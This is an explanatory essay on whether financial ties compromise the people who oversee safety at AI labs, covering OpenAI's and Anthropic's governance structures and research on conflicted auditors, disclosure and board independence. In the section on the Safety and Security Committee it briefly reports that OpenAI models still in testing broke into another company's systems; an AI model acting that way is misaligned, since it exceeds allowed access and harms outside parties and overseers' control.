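# Financial Ties and the Independence of AI Lab Safety Overseers

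## Who oversees AI labs and how money reaches them

AI labs are companies that train large, general-purpose AI models. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Building these models costs billions of dollars, and much of that money comes from investors, chip suppliers and cloud companies that expect a return. Some of these labs warn that their technology could do catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by giving certain people formal power to put safety, or a public mission, ahead of profit.

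An overseer is a person or body with formal power to check an AI company's safety decisions, such as a director, committee member or trustee. A financial tie is any interest through which an overseer, or the overseer's own institution, gains or loses money when the AI company does well or badly. Ties matter because safety decisions can cost the company money. For example, holding a model back for three more months of testing reduces sales, and an overseer who would share that loss has a private reason to vote against the delay.

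### Boards, and the bodies above them

Every corporation has a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while managers run the company day to day. By default, the board answers to stockholders. Anthropic, explaining its own unusual structure in 2023, attributed this to stockholders' power to elect, remove and sue directors, and to the common practice of paying directors in stock. Customers and the general public have no comparable influence over a board.

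The most influential stockholders in a startup are often a few investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review article on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, describes how venture capital firms that invest in a risky company usually insist on board seats to reduce their risk. Those seats let them influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold.

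Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages other people's interests. These are a duty of care, to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, not to use their position for their own gain. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and with no personal stake. A personal stake weakens that deference, and the usual precaution is recusal, which means taking no part in the decision.

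An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and whom the board judges free of relationships that would compromise their judgment. The exact test varies. Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list its shares, rules out anyone who worked for the company in the past three years, and anyone who received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period for something other than board service. Owning the company's stock does not by itself rule a person out, so a director can be independent under Nasdaq's rules and still hold a fortune in the company's shares. A "financially disinterested" person holds no equity or profit share in the company they oversee, but may still stand to gain or lose a lot of money from its performance in other ways.

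Boards delegate particular jobs, such as auditing the accounts or setting executive pay, to committees of their own members. What a committee can do depends on the authority the board gives it, and who sits on it matters as much. When OpenAI set up its first Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the committee's four leaders, so he was in effect helping to check himself.

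OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. PBC directors can turn down profit for the sake of the purpose, but the public cannot make them do so. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Under the same statute, a director's own stock in a PBC does not by itself create a conflict of interest in the balancing, unless it would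 in an ordinary corporation. A director with a large shareholding can therefore take part in weighing shareholders' interests against the public's.

Anthropic conceded much of this in 2023. Its case for going further rested on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal imposes on people who never agreed to it. A factory's customers and workers can bargain with its owners, but the neighbours who breathe its smoke usually can't. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before, so it thought ordinary corporate governance would serve the public badly. If that is right, someone other than the stockholders has to choose at least some of the directors. The two companies gave this power to different people.

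OpenAI has a controlling nonprofit, a charity with the right to choose the company's directors. A charity has no owners, and its own directors owe their duty to its mission. State attorneys general enforce that duty. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an episode on the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, explains that the mission also takes legal precedence over profit on safety and security questions inside the for-profit company.

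Anthropic uses a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of particular people, and Anthropic's serves the company's own public benefit purpose. The trust holds a special class of shares, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes as the foundation of the arrangement. These shares pay nothing but carry the power to elect directors.

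### The overseers in December 2026

- The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, with Bret Taylor in the chair and Altman among them; the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince in July 2026 and Paul Christiano in September, which makes eleven, nine of whom also vote on the Group's board.
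- The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, a power that Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, counts among the nonprofit's main rights. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation put Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, on it as well; both men attend the Group's board only as observers without a vote.
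- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors, on terms that were still undisclosed in late October according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, gives its members as Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Stubbs, with a fifth seat vacant.
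- Anthropic's board takes the actual decisions. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust's directors in early October were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat empty, alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei for the common shareholders and Yasmin Razavi for the investors.
- Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Alphabet's board is the one above it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.
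- Meta's AI work comes under Meta's own board. Mark Zuckerberg chairs it, runs the company and holds most of the votes.
- Microsoft has an ordinary board and no controlling shareholder. It is also a large investor in a rival lab, with roughly 27 percent of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed.
- xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026, so SpaceX's board sits above it, and Musk controls SpaceX.

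No outside charity or trust chooses the directors of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pay outside directors partly in company stock, the default that Anthropic described. A director there who wanted to hold back a model on safety grounds would have a director's ordinary powers and no special mandate.

Anthropic is closer to these companies than the trust alone would suggest. Its registration statement provides for a founders' share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, a design that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares to the ones Zuckerberg and Musk use. The founders' votes do not apply to the trust's four seats, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Nasdaq also treats Anthropic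 as a "controlled company", which excuses it from some independence requirements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic uses this exemption to have its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee that handles nominations. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

### How money reaches an overseer

The most direct way money reaches an overseer is through equity in the lab. If a director holds $20 million of the lab's shares and halting a release lowers the share price by 10%, she loses $2 million. Options make the effect stronger, because an option to buy at a fixed price can lose all its value after a modest fall in the share price. Most people have equity in mind when they ask whether an overseer has a conflict of interest, and Anthropic's trust excludes it. Anthropic (2026) stated when announcing Bernanke's appointment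 that the trustees hold no equity in the company.

An overseer may instead own part of a company that does business with the lab. Labs buy chips and data-center space, and thousands of other companies build products on their models. A trustee might own a third of a software firm whose only product will run on the lab's next model, so a delay to the model would also delay the product.

Overseers can also have financial ties to a lab through investment funds. A lab, or one of its executives, may run or back a fund that invests in young companies, and Fan and Nguyen discuss such funds at both OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, a director might have $1 million in a venture fund managed by the lab's chief executive, where half the startups depend on early access to the lab's models. Her return would then depend both on the lab's success and on staying on good terms with the executive she is supposed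 to supervise.

An overseer's main job can also create a financial tie to the lab. Suppose a committee member runs an insurance company that has just signed a five-year contract for the lab's models at a steep discount. Even if he owns no stock in either company, his bonus and reputation may depend on the contract going well. The lab can also be a customer of the overseer's employer. Nonprofit employers can have similar ties, as when a university department depends on the lab's grants.

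Compute deals, which are long contracts for chips or data-center capacity, can affect overseers without paying them, because they make delay more expensive for the company. A lab that owes $1 billion a month for data centers, whether or not it has a new model to sell, spends $3 billion during a three-month halt, before counting lost sales. To support the halt, even a director with no shares has to vote for something that managers can describe, perhaps accurately, as a threat to the company's survival, and a director with shares has more to lose than before. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two real examples of such pressure, notes on which the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash and a right for Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Under terms like those, a pause that cuts revenue could also cut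 funding.

Overseers also depend on the company for the staff and information they need to do their work. A hypothetical trustee is paid $300,000 a year by the lab, has no staff of her own, and learns about a model's safety test results from the product team's summary. The fee may make her reluctant to lose her seat. The summary is probably the bigger problem, since she can't object to a risk she doesn't know about.

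The last route is the overseeing body's own wealth. A foundation that keeps nine tenths of its endowment in the lab's stock might have to cancel a vaccine program if halting a release lowered the stock price. The directors don't gain or lose money themselves. Their incentive comes from the good the foundation could do with the money, which makes it harder to dismiss as greed. This route is also the easiest to find in the record. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI Group at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, so a 5 percent fall from that level would cost the charity $6.5 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive further shares, which pays out if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI presents the equity as a strength, "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". The equity certainly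 gives the Foundation a reason to want growth, but whether it also gives a reason to want caution depends on whether an accident would hurt the share price more than a delay would, and on whether the directors expect an accident at all.

### A director with no shares in the lab

All the numbers in this example are invented. A director of an AI lab owns no stock in the lab but has $50 million of stock in the company that supplies its chips. Her board has to decide whether to hold back a new model for six months of extra safety testing. If it does, the lab will delay its next chip order, and the supplier's stock will fall by 5 percent.

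$50,000,000 × 0.05 = $2,500,000

A delay would cost her $2.5 million. Suppose the lab prohibits directors from holding its equity. She complies fully. A colleague who had kept $100,000 of the lab's shares would be in breach, though he would lose $10,000 if they fell by 10 percent. The rule prohibits his tie but allows hers, which is 250 times larger, because it is based on which company issued the stock rather than how a delay would affect the director's wealth.

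Other common rules might not cover her either. Rules on related-party transactions apply to deals between the company and a business in which a director has an interest, and a decision to hold back a model is not a deal. Nasdaq's rules specifically bar a director from counting as independent if she is an executive, partner or controlling shareholder of a large supplier, but they leave passive holdings to her fellow directors' judgment. A duty to disclose outside holdings and step out of any decision that could change their value by more than a set amount would cover her. A strict version might leave too few directors to hold a vote, because chip companies are among the most valuable in the world and many wealthy people own their stock.

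The $2.5 million is a loss on paper, which she could wait out if the stock recovered. She also has only one vote of several, so if voting for the delay makes it only 20 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of that vote is $500,000. Either sum might matter little to a billionaire. The estimate also depends heavily on the 5 percent fall in the stock. A supplier with hundreds of customers would see its stock hardly move on one lab's delay, while the stock of a supplier that gets a third of its revenue from the lab could fall much further.

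### Four questions to keep apart

Concluding from an overseer's stock in a lab that its safety board is a sham requires answering four questions, which call for different evidence. People who argue about conflicted overseers tend to skip these questions.

1. Does the tie exist? Financial filings, court records and press reports can settle this, when the holding is of a kind that someone has to disclose.
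2. Does a rule cover it? The answer is in charters, bylaws, recusal policies and exchange rules, so far as the company publishes them.
3. Did it change a decision? This is the hardest to answer, because it takes a view on what the same person would have done without the money.
4. Did the structure hold? That is, when safety and money pulled in different directions, did the overseers keep their power and use it?

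The invented director has a financial tie that the no-equity rule does not cover. We cannot tell from the example how she will vote, and she may well vote for the delay and accept the loss.

Oversight can also fail when no overseer has a personal stake. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Fan and Nguyen describe pressure from investors and employees. Overseers with large holdings could also still stop a release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a reasonable standard for the fourth question, though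 much of what boards decide about safety never becomes visible from outside.

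## What research outside AI shows about overseers with financial ties

Nobody has run an experiment on the boards of AI labs, and there are too few boards for statistical analysis, but researchers have studied the same problem in other fields for decades. Factories pay the auditors who measure their pollution, drug companies pay doctors who prescribe their drugs, and chief executives help choose the directors who set their salaries. The cleanest evidence comes from the factories, because researchers changed who paid the auditors and then measured the effect.

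### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Normally the plant chooses the auditor and pays the bill, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system as a control group. For the other half they made four changes:

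1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a real audit.
3. They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the engineers'.

The old audits, which continued at the control plants, were unreliable. Auditors reported 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but engineers who repeated the measurements found 59 percent above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

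Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the average effect, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings.

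This trial tested four changes as a package, and the results don't show how much each one contributed, so it doesn't prove that overseers should have no financial tie to the company. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor on a flat fee can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and checks achieve little if plants can keep hiring the most lenient auditor. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, although the researchers did not randomize that change. By the second year, auditors in the new system had a direct financial interest in reporting accurately.

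### Disclosing the conflict

A cheaper remedy is to leave the money where it is and tell people about it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins, and Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. The participants were 147 students. Some of them, the "estimators", saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and had to guess its value. The others, the "advisors", could examine the jar closely and gave an estimator a written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for an accurate guess. What the advisors earned depended on the group:

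| Advisors earned more if the guess was | Did estimators know this? | Average advice | Advice compared with the advisor's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | yes | $16.48 | within $1 |
| high | no | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| high | yes | $24.16 | more than $7 higher |

The jars held $18.16 on average. A few dollars of pay was enough to distort the advice, and disclosing the conflict roughly doubled the distortion. Cain suggests that advisors may feel less guilty about exaggerating once the listener "has been warned", and that they may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect the listener to apply.

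Listeners usually don't know how much to discount what a conflicted adviser tells them, so disclosing the conflict may not help. In another experiment in the thesis, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some of them first read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Similarly, a trustee who reads the product team's summary of a safety test knows who wrote it, but the summary may still shape what she thinks.

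The finding about advisors has held up better than the finding about the people they advise. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, ran further experiments on why disclosure backfires. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat that work, by Sah in 2019, and classifies it as a success. Sah again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no effect on the people who received the advice.

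Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three such cases. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisors could build a reputation, Church and Kuang when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisors worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that many of the advisors in these experiments knew the right answer, exactly or within a narrow range, so biased advice was plainly a lie. In the original coin experiment the range was wide, so an advisor could lean toward the profitable answer and half believe it. Cain is defending his own work, but Church and Kuang had conceded much the same point about theirs. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisors a reputation to protect and still found that mandatory disclosure can make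 the problem worse. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

The decision to release an AI model is much more like the wide-range case than the narrow-range one. Safety tests rarely give a single number that everyone accepts, so a director who would profit from the release can approve it in good faith, and nobody can show that she was wrong to do so. If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure works worst in this kind of case.

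### Directors who pass the independence test

Company directors resemble AI overseers more closely than auditors or students do, and researchers have data on thousands of directors. But researchers can't assign directors to companies at random, so their studies can only find correlations between features of boards. They mostly judge a board by how much it pays the chief executive and whether it replaces them when the company does badly.

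Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at Fortune 100 companies, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. They found that 87 percent of the boards were independent by the usual test, which covers only financial and family ties, but only 62 percent were independent when social ties also counted. The boards that met this stricter test paid their chief executives less and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

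Companies may also choose people who already agree with them. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) tested this by studying independent directors who had previously covered the same company as stock analysts, so their earlier opinions of it were on record. About 82 percent of these analysts' recommendations on the companies that later appointed them were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 57 percent of all other analysts' recommendations. They were also worse than average as analysts. Checking directors' finances on the day of appointment would not reveal this bias.

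The timing of an appointment matters too. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rises, the chief executive's pay goes up without a matching increase in its link to performance, and the chief executive becomes less likely to lose the job over poor results. According to *External Networking*, an article in the Journal of Finance, powerful chief executives are also more likely to bring in directors they already have ties to. Coles and colleagues' measure doesn't work well at a founder-led company such as Anthropic, where practically every director joined after the chief executive. At such a company, who made the appointment matters more, and outsiders often can't find out. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, found that for 74 percent of new independent directors,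 American companies did not disclose who had recommended them, despite a disclosure rule.

Some ties seem to help. The University of South Carolina's *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay* summarizes research in which independent directors with longer and stronger connections to one another set CEO pay more in line with shareholders' returns. One plausible reason is that directors find it easier to oppose a chief executive alongside colleagues they trust. If so, a newly appointed group of strangers could be independent of management and still too timid to confront it.

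### The case for overseers with a stake

A director with no shares loses nothing when managers waste the company's money, so she may not work very hard to find out whether they do. This is the best argument against requiring overseers to have no financial stake, and some evidence supports it. Bhagat and Bolton (2008), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Performance*, found that American companies whose directors owned more stock went on to perform better. Their boards were also more likely to replace the chief executive when performance was poor. People like to hold stock in companies they expect to do well, which might partly explain the first result but explains the second less easily.

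Industry knowledge also helps directors oversee managers. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found less manipulation of reported earnings at companies where independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee. Chief executives received less excess pay when such directors sat on the pay committee. At an AI lab, a director who can't follow a safety evaluation has to ask the managers what it means. Many of the people who can follow one have worked for a lab or received money from one, so a rule against any past tie would exclude a lot of the best candidates.

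The argument for overseers owning stock is weaker in AI safety than in ordinary business. Directors in these studies were protecting shareholders from managers, and owning shares gave them a reason to do that well. A safety overseer often has to protect outsiders from a decision that shareholders and managers both like. If a lab is worth $300 billion and an accident with its model would do $1 trillion of damage, shareholders can lose at most $300 billion, because they aren't liable for the company's debts, and outsiders would bear the rest. Stock would give a director some reason to prevent the accident, but that reason would reflect less than a third of the damage, and she would weigh it against a much more certain profit from release.

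The argument from knowledge still holds despite this objection, because an expert can sell her shares and keep her expertise. Selling removes her financial interest in the share price, but it doesn't make her neutral, because she may still have friends at the lab and hope to work there again.

In principle, paying overseers for being right, as the Gujarat researchers did, would be better than giving them an ownership stake or no stake at all. The researchers could do this because an engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the reading. When a board blocks a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done, so the decision can't be checked in the same way. It might be feasible to pay overseers for the accuracy of specific forecasts, such as whether a model will pass a given test, but probably not for good judgment about rare catastrophes.

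### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Very few companies have had both profit-seeking investors and a separate group with the power to overrule them for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter (2026) count three in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They call the people with this power "guardians".

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that nine of the eleven seats on the Ben & Jerry's board would go to independent directors, who chose their own successors and whom Unilever could not remove. The board had authority over the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who ran the staff. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board says it talked Unilever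 out of closing a Vermont factory in 2008, which would be an early success for the structure.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the license of the ice cream company's Israeli licensee, because it wanted to end sales in the West Bank. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever's stock fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and that several American states sold nearly $1 billion of holdings. The dispute can't account for the whole fall, because Unilever also made an unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business during those six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. It spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as The Magnum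 Ice Cream Company. That December, Ben & Jerry's set term limits for its directors and removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Most of the independent directors have since left.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and defeated their own purpose. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, after which some of the company's most safety-minded researchers left. They think guardians can do too much as well as too little, because they answer to nobody and have no incentive to pursue the mission well. Critics of such boards usually predict the second failure, in which guardians give in to commercial pressure. On Fried and Reiter's view, Anthropic's decision to let a large enough majority of stockholders remove its trust's directors is a sensible precaution, though they accept that it also makes those directors more likely to do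 too little.

This is a useful warning, but it rests on two failures out of three cases. Fried also gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers, so he is not a complete outsider. The claim that the Ben & Jerry's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted is a bit strong, because the licensee was already selling in the West Bank before 2021. The directors ended up roughly where they started, except that the license no longer expires.

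Another explanation for the defeat is that the board had too little power. It could announce a policy, but Unilever appointed the chief executive who had to carry it out, and he added a promise to stay in Israel to the announcement against the board's wishes. OpenAI's directors had far more formal authority, but they failed because the staff preferred to follow Altman. In both cases, the guardians lacked the cooperation of the people who did the work. Making guardians easier to remove, as Fried and Reiter suggest, would not secure that cooperation.

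By 2025 Ben & Jerry's was giving about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity. Mittal was a trustee of the foundation, which supported the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she ran. This gave her a financial tie to the company through her nonprofit and a reason to stay on good terms with Unilever, the parent company, but she fought Unilever anyway. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Unilever was threatening to cut off the foundation's money, so the tie gave Unilever bargaining power even though it hadn't kept her quiet.

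### Companies that foundations own

The longest record of mission-minded owners comes from industrial foundations, which are charitable or private foundations that control a business. They are common in Denmark, where one controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Founders may tend to leave healthy, stable companies to foundations, which would explain part of the difference.

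Danish foundations offer good evidence that a structure like OpenAI's can last, since the OpenAI Foundation also controls a company and has most of its wealth in that company's stock. But they offer almost no evidence about whether a foundation would halt a profitable product that it thought was dangerous, because a company can last for a century without ever giving up profit for a mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey want much the same things as the other investors, so they seldom have to choose between mission and profit. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have missions that could cost money, but no outside investors to object. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out the company's chair and six other directors in October 2025, it complained that the company had been too slow to respond to the American market for obesity drugs.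 That is strong oversight, but any large shareholder might have done the same.

### What applies to a handful of AI overseers

The Gujarat trial applies most directly to the people who supply overseers with information. A lab that hires an outside firm to test a model is in the same position as a plant that hires its own auditor. A board could have someone else choose the testing firm, pay the firm from a fund the lab doesn't control, and have a third party repeat a fifth of the tests. These measures would work with a small number of labs and wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a particular director is biased.

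This research is harder to apply to directors and trustees. OpenAI's nonprofit has eleven directors and Anthropic's trust has four members, and an average over hundreds of boards is a poor guide to what any one of these people will do. They are also wealthier than the students in the coin experiment, who skewed their advice for a few dollars. A billionaire might not notice a few million dollars and may care far more about her reputation. Nobody has tested whether experts with very large sums at stake behave like those students.

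The director studies apply only partly to AI labs. Their evidence about selection should apply, because a chief executive who can influence appointments has the same reason to prefer friendly overseers in any industry. Their measures of good oversight are less relevant because they reflect how well a board serves shareholders, for example by dismissing a chief executive after weak results. At an AI lab, the same board might dismiss a chief executive for delaying a release.

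Honest overseers also need someone to act on what they find. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, and the plants that cleaned up were those most likely to face that penalty. A safety committee's findings will have a similar effect on a lab only if the lab's managers expect the committee, or someone else, to stop a release.

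## What OpenAI's governing documents require

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to stop a release, but it might not have kept that power if two state attorneys general had not reviewed the company's restructuring. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed making its nonprofit a minority shareholder that would fund health care, education and science but have no control over the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review, and California's, Rob Bonta, conducted his own. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote to Bonta that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025). In late October, both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in return for about 20 commitments (the "restructuring agreements").

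The fullest public text of OpenAI's commitments is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that neither side can end without the other's written consent. Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same commitments, according to the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Some of the commitments also appear in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of its stock. Lawyers often call such a certificate a charter, but the "OpenAI Charter" is a separate, older statement of the company's principles.

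### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of stock, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell itself or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock, or to amend its certificate in a way that particularly hurts the Class N holder. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create other stock that can vote on directors.

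The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock. It has to tell California's attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that weakens Class N rights, and giving up the stock would presumably count as one of these. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the decision.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the certificate article by article, explains that removal requires a two-thirds vote and that shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. The Group's board has nine directors, so the limit is three. The Foundation, not these shareholders, chooses the replacements.

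They would also struggle to win the vote. Suppose each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26 percent against a removal. The other shareholders have 74 percent between them and need two thirds of the total:

66.7 ÷ 74 = 0.90

If the Foundation opposed removing a director, nine tenths of the other shares would have to vote for removal. Microsoft, with roughly 27 percent at closing, could block it by voting with the Foundation. Not For Private Gain still raises two concerns about the power: shareholders would use it on directors they thought too attached to the mission, and new share issues shrink the Foundation's vote. A director might also behave differently just because she knows the largest investors could try to remove her.

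### The mission-only rule

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against shareholders' returns as a PBC's directors normally do. The California Attorney General's memorandum excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers everything the SSC's members do in that role. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned over the restructuring, told 80,000 Hours that having the rule in the certificate matters because the certificate is public and hard to change. The rule should also help shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock if they sue a board for putting profit ahead of safety.

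OpenAI hasn't explained what it means by "safety and security", so nobody outside the company knows how widely the rule applies. Releasing a new model surely counts, but cutting the budget for safety tests, lobbying against a safety law or selling models to the military might not. Where the rule doesn't apply, directors go back to balancing the mission against profit.

The mission is also loosely worded. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor quoted in Fortune (2026), objected that it doesn't mention safety, which will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. He is mostly right, although the nonprofit's certificate, which 80,000 Hours read out, adds that the nonprofit "may" support efforts to develop the technology safely.

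A director could therefore decide in good faith that humanity benefits from a faster release, perhaps because the model will help find new drugs, or because a less careful rival will otherwise release one first. The rule excludes profit as an acceptable reason, but it does little about a director who would profit and has sincerely come to believe one of the other reasons. The advisors in the coin experiment may have come to exaggerate in the same way.

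OpenAI also agreed that the Group would use the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This would be very unusual for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. As Not For Private Gain points out, the promise isn't in the Group's certificate, where it would have to be to bind the Group legally.

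### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, so its members owe their duty to the mission. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and a contract between the Foundation and the Group gives it "an effective approval right" over the Group's work in that area. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Managers therefore can't overcome an objection just by showing that the model passed its tests.

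The committee's power over unreleased models is less clear. The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, but a lab can train and use a model for months before releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so a power that applied only at release would come too late to prevent some accidents. The committee's oversight of "model development" probably covers unreleased models, but whether the committee can stop a training run depends on the wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

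The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the Group. He can attend all meetings of its board and committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. These rights should keep him as well informed as the Group's board, but they don't give him a way to learn about problems that managers haven't reported to the board.

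The Foundation can also get information through a Support and Services Agreement, which requires the Group to provide employees, research, models and other help free of charge, so far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Group can't end the agreement without the Foundation's consent. As written, the terms are generous, and a determined committee could use them to get a lot of information and help.

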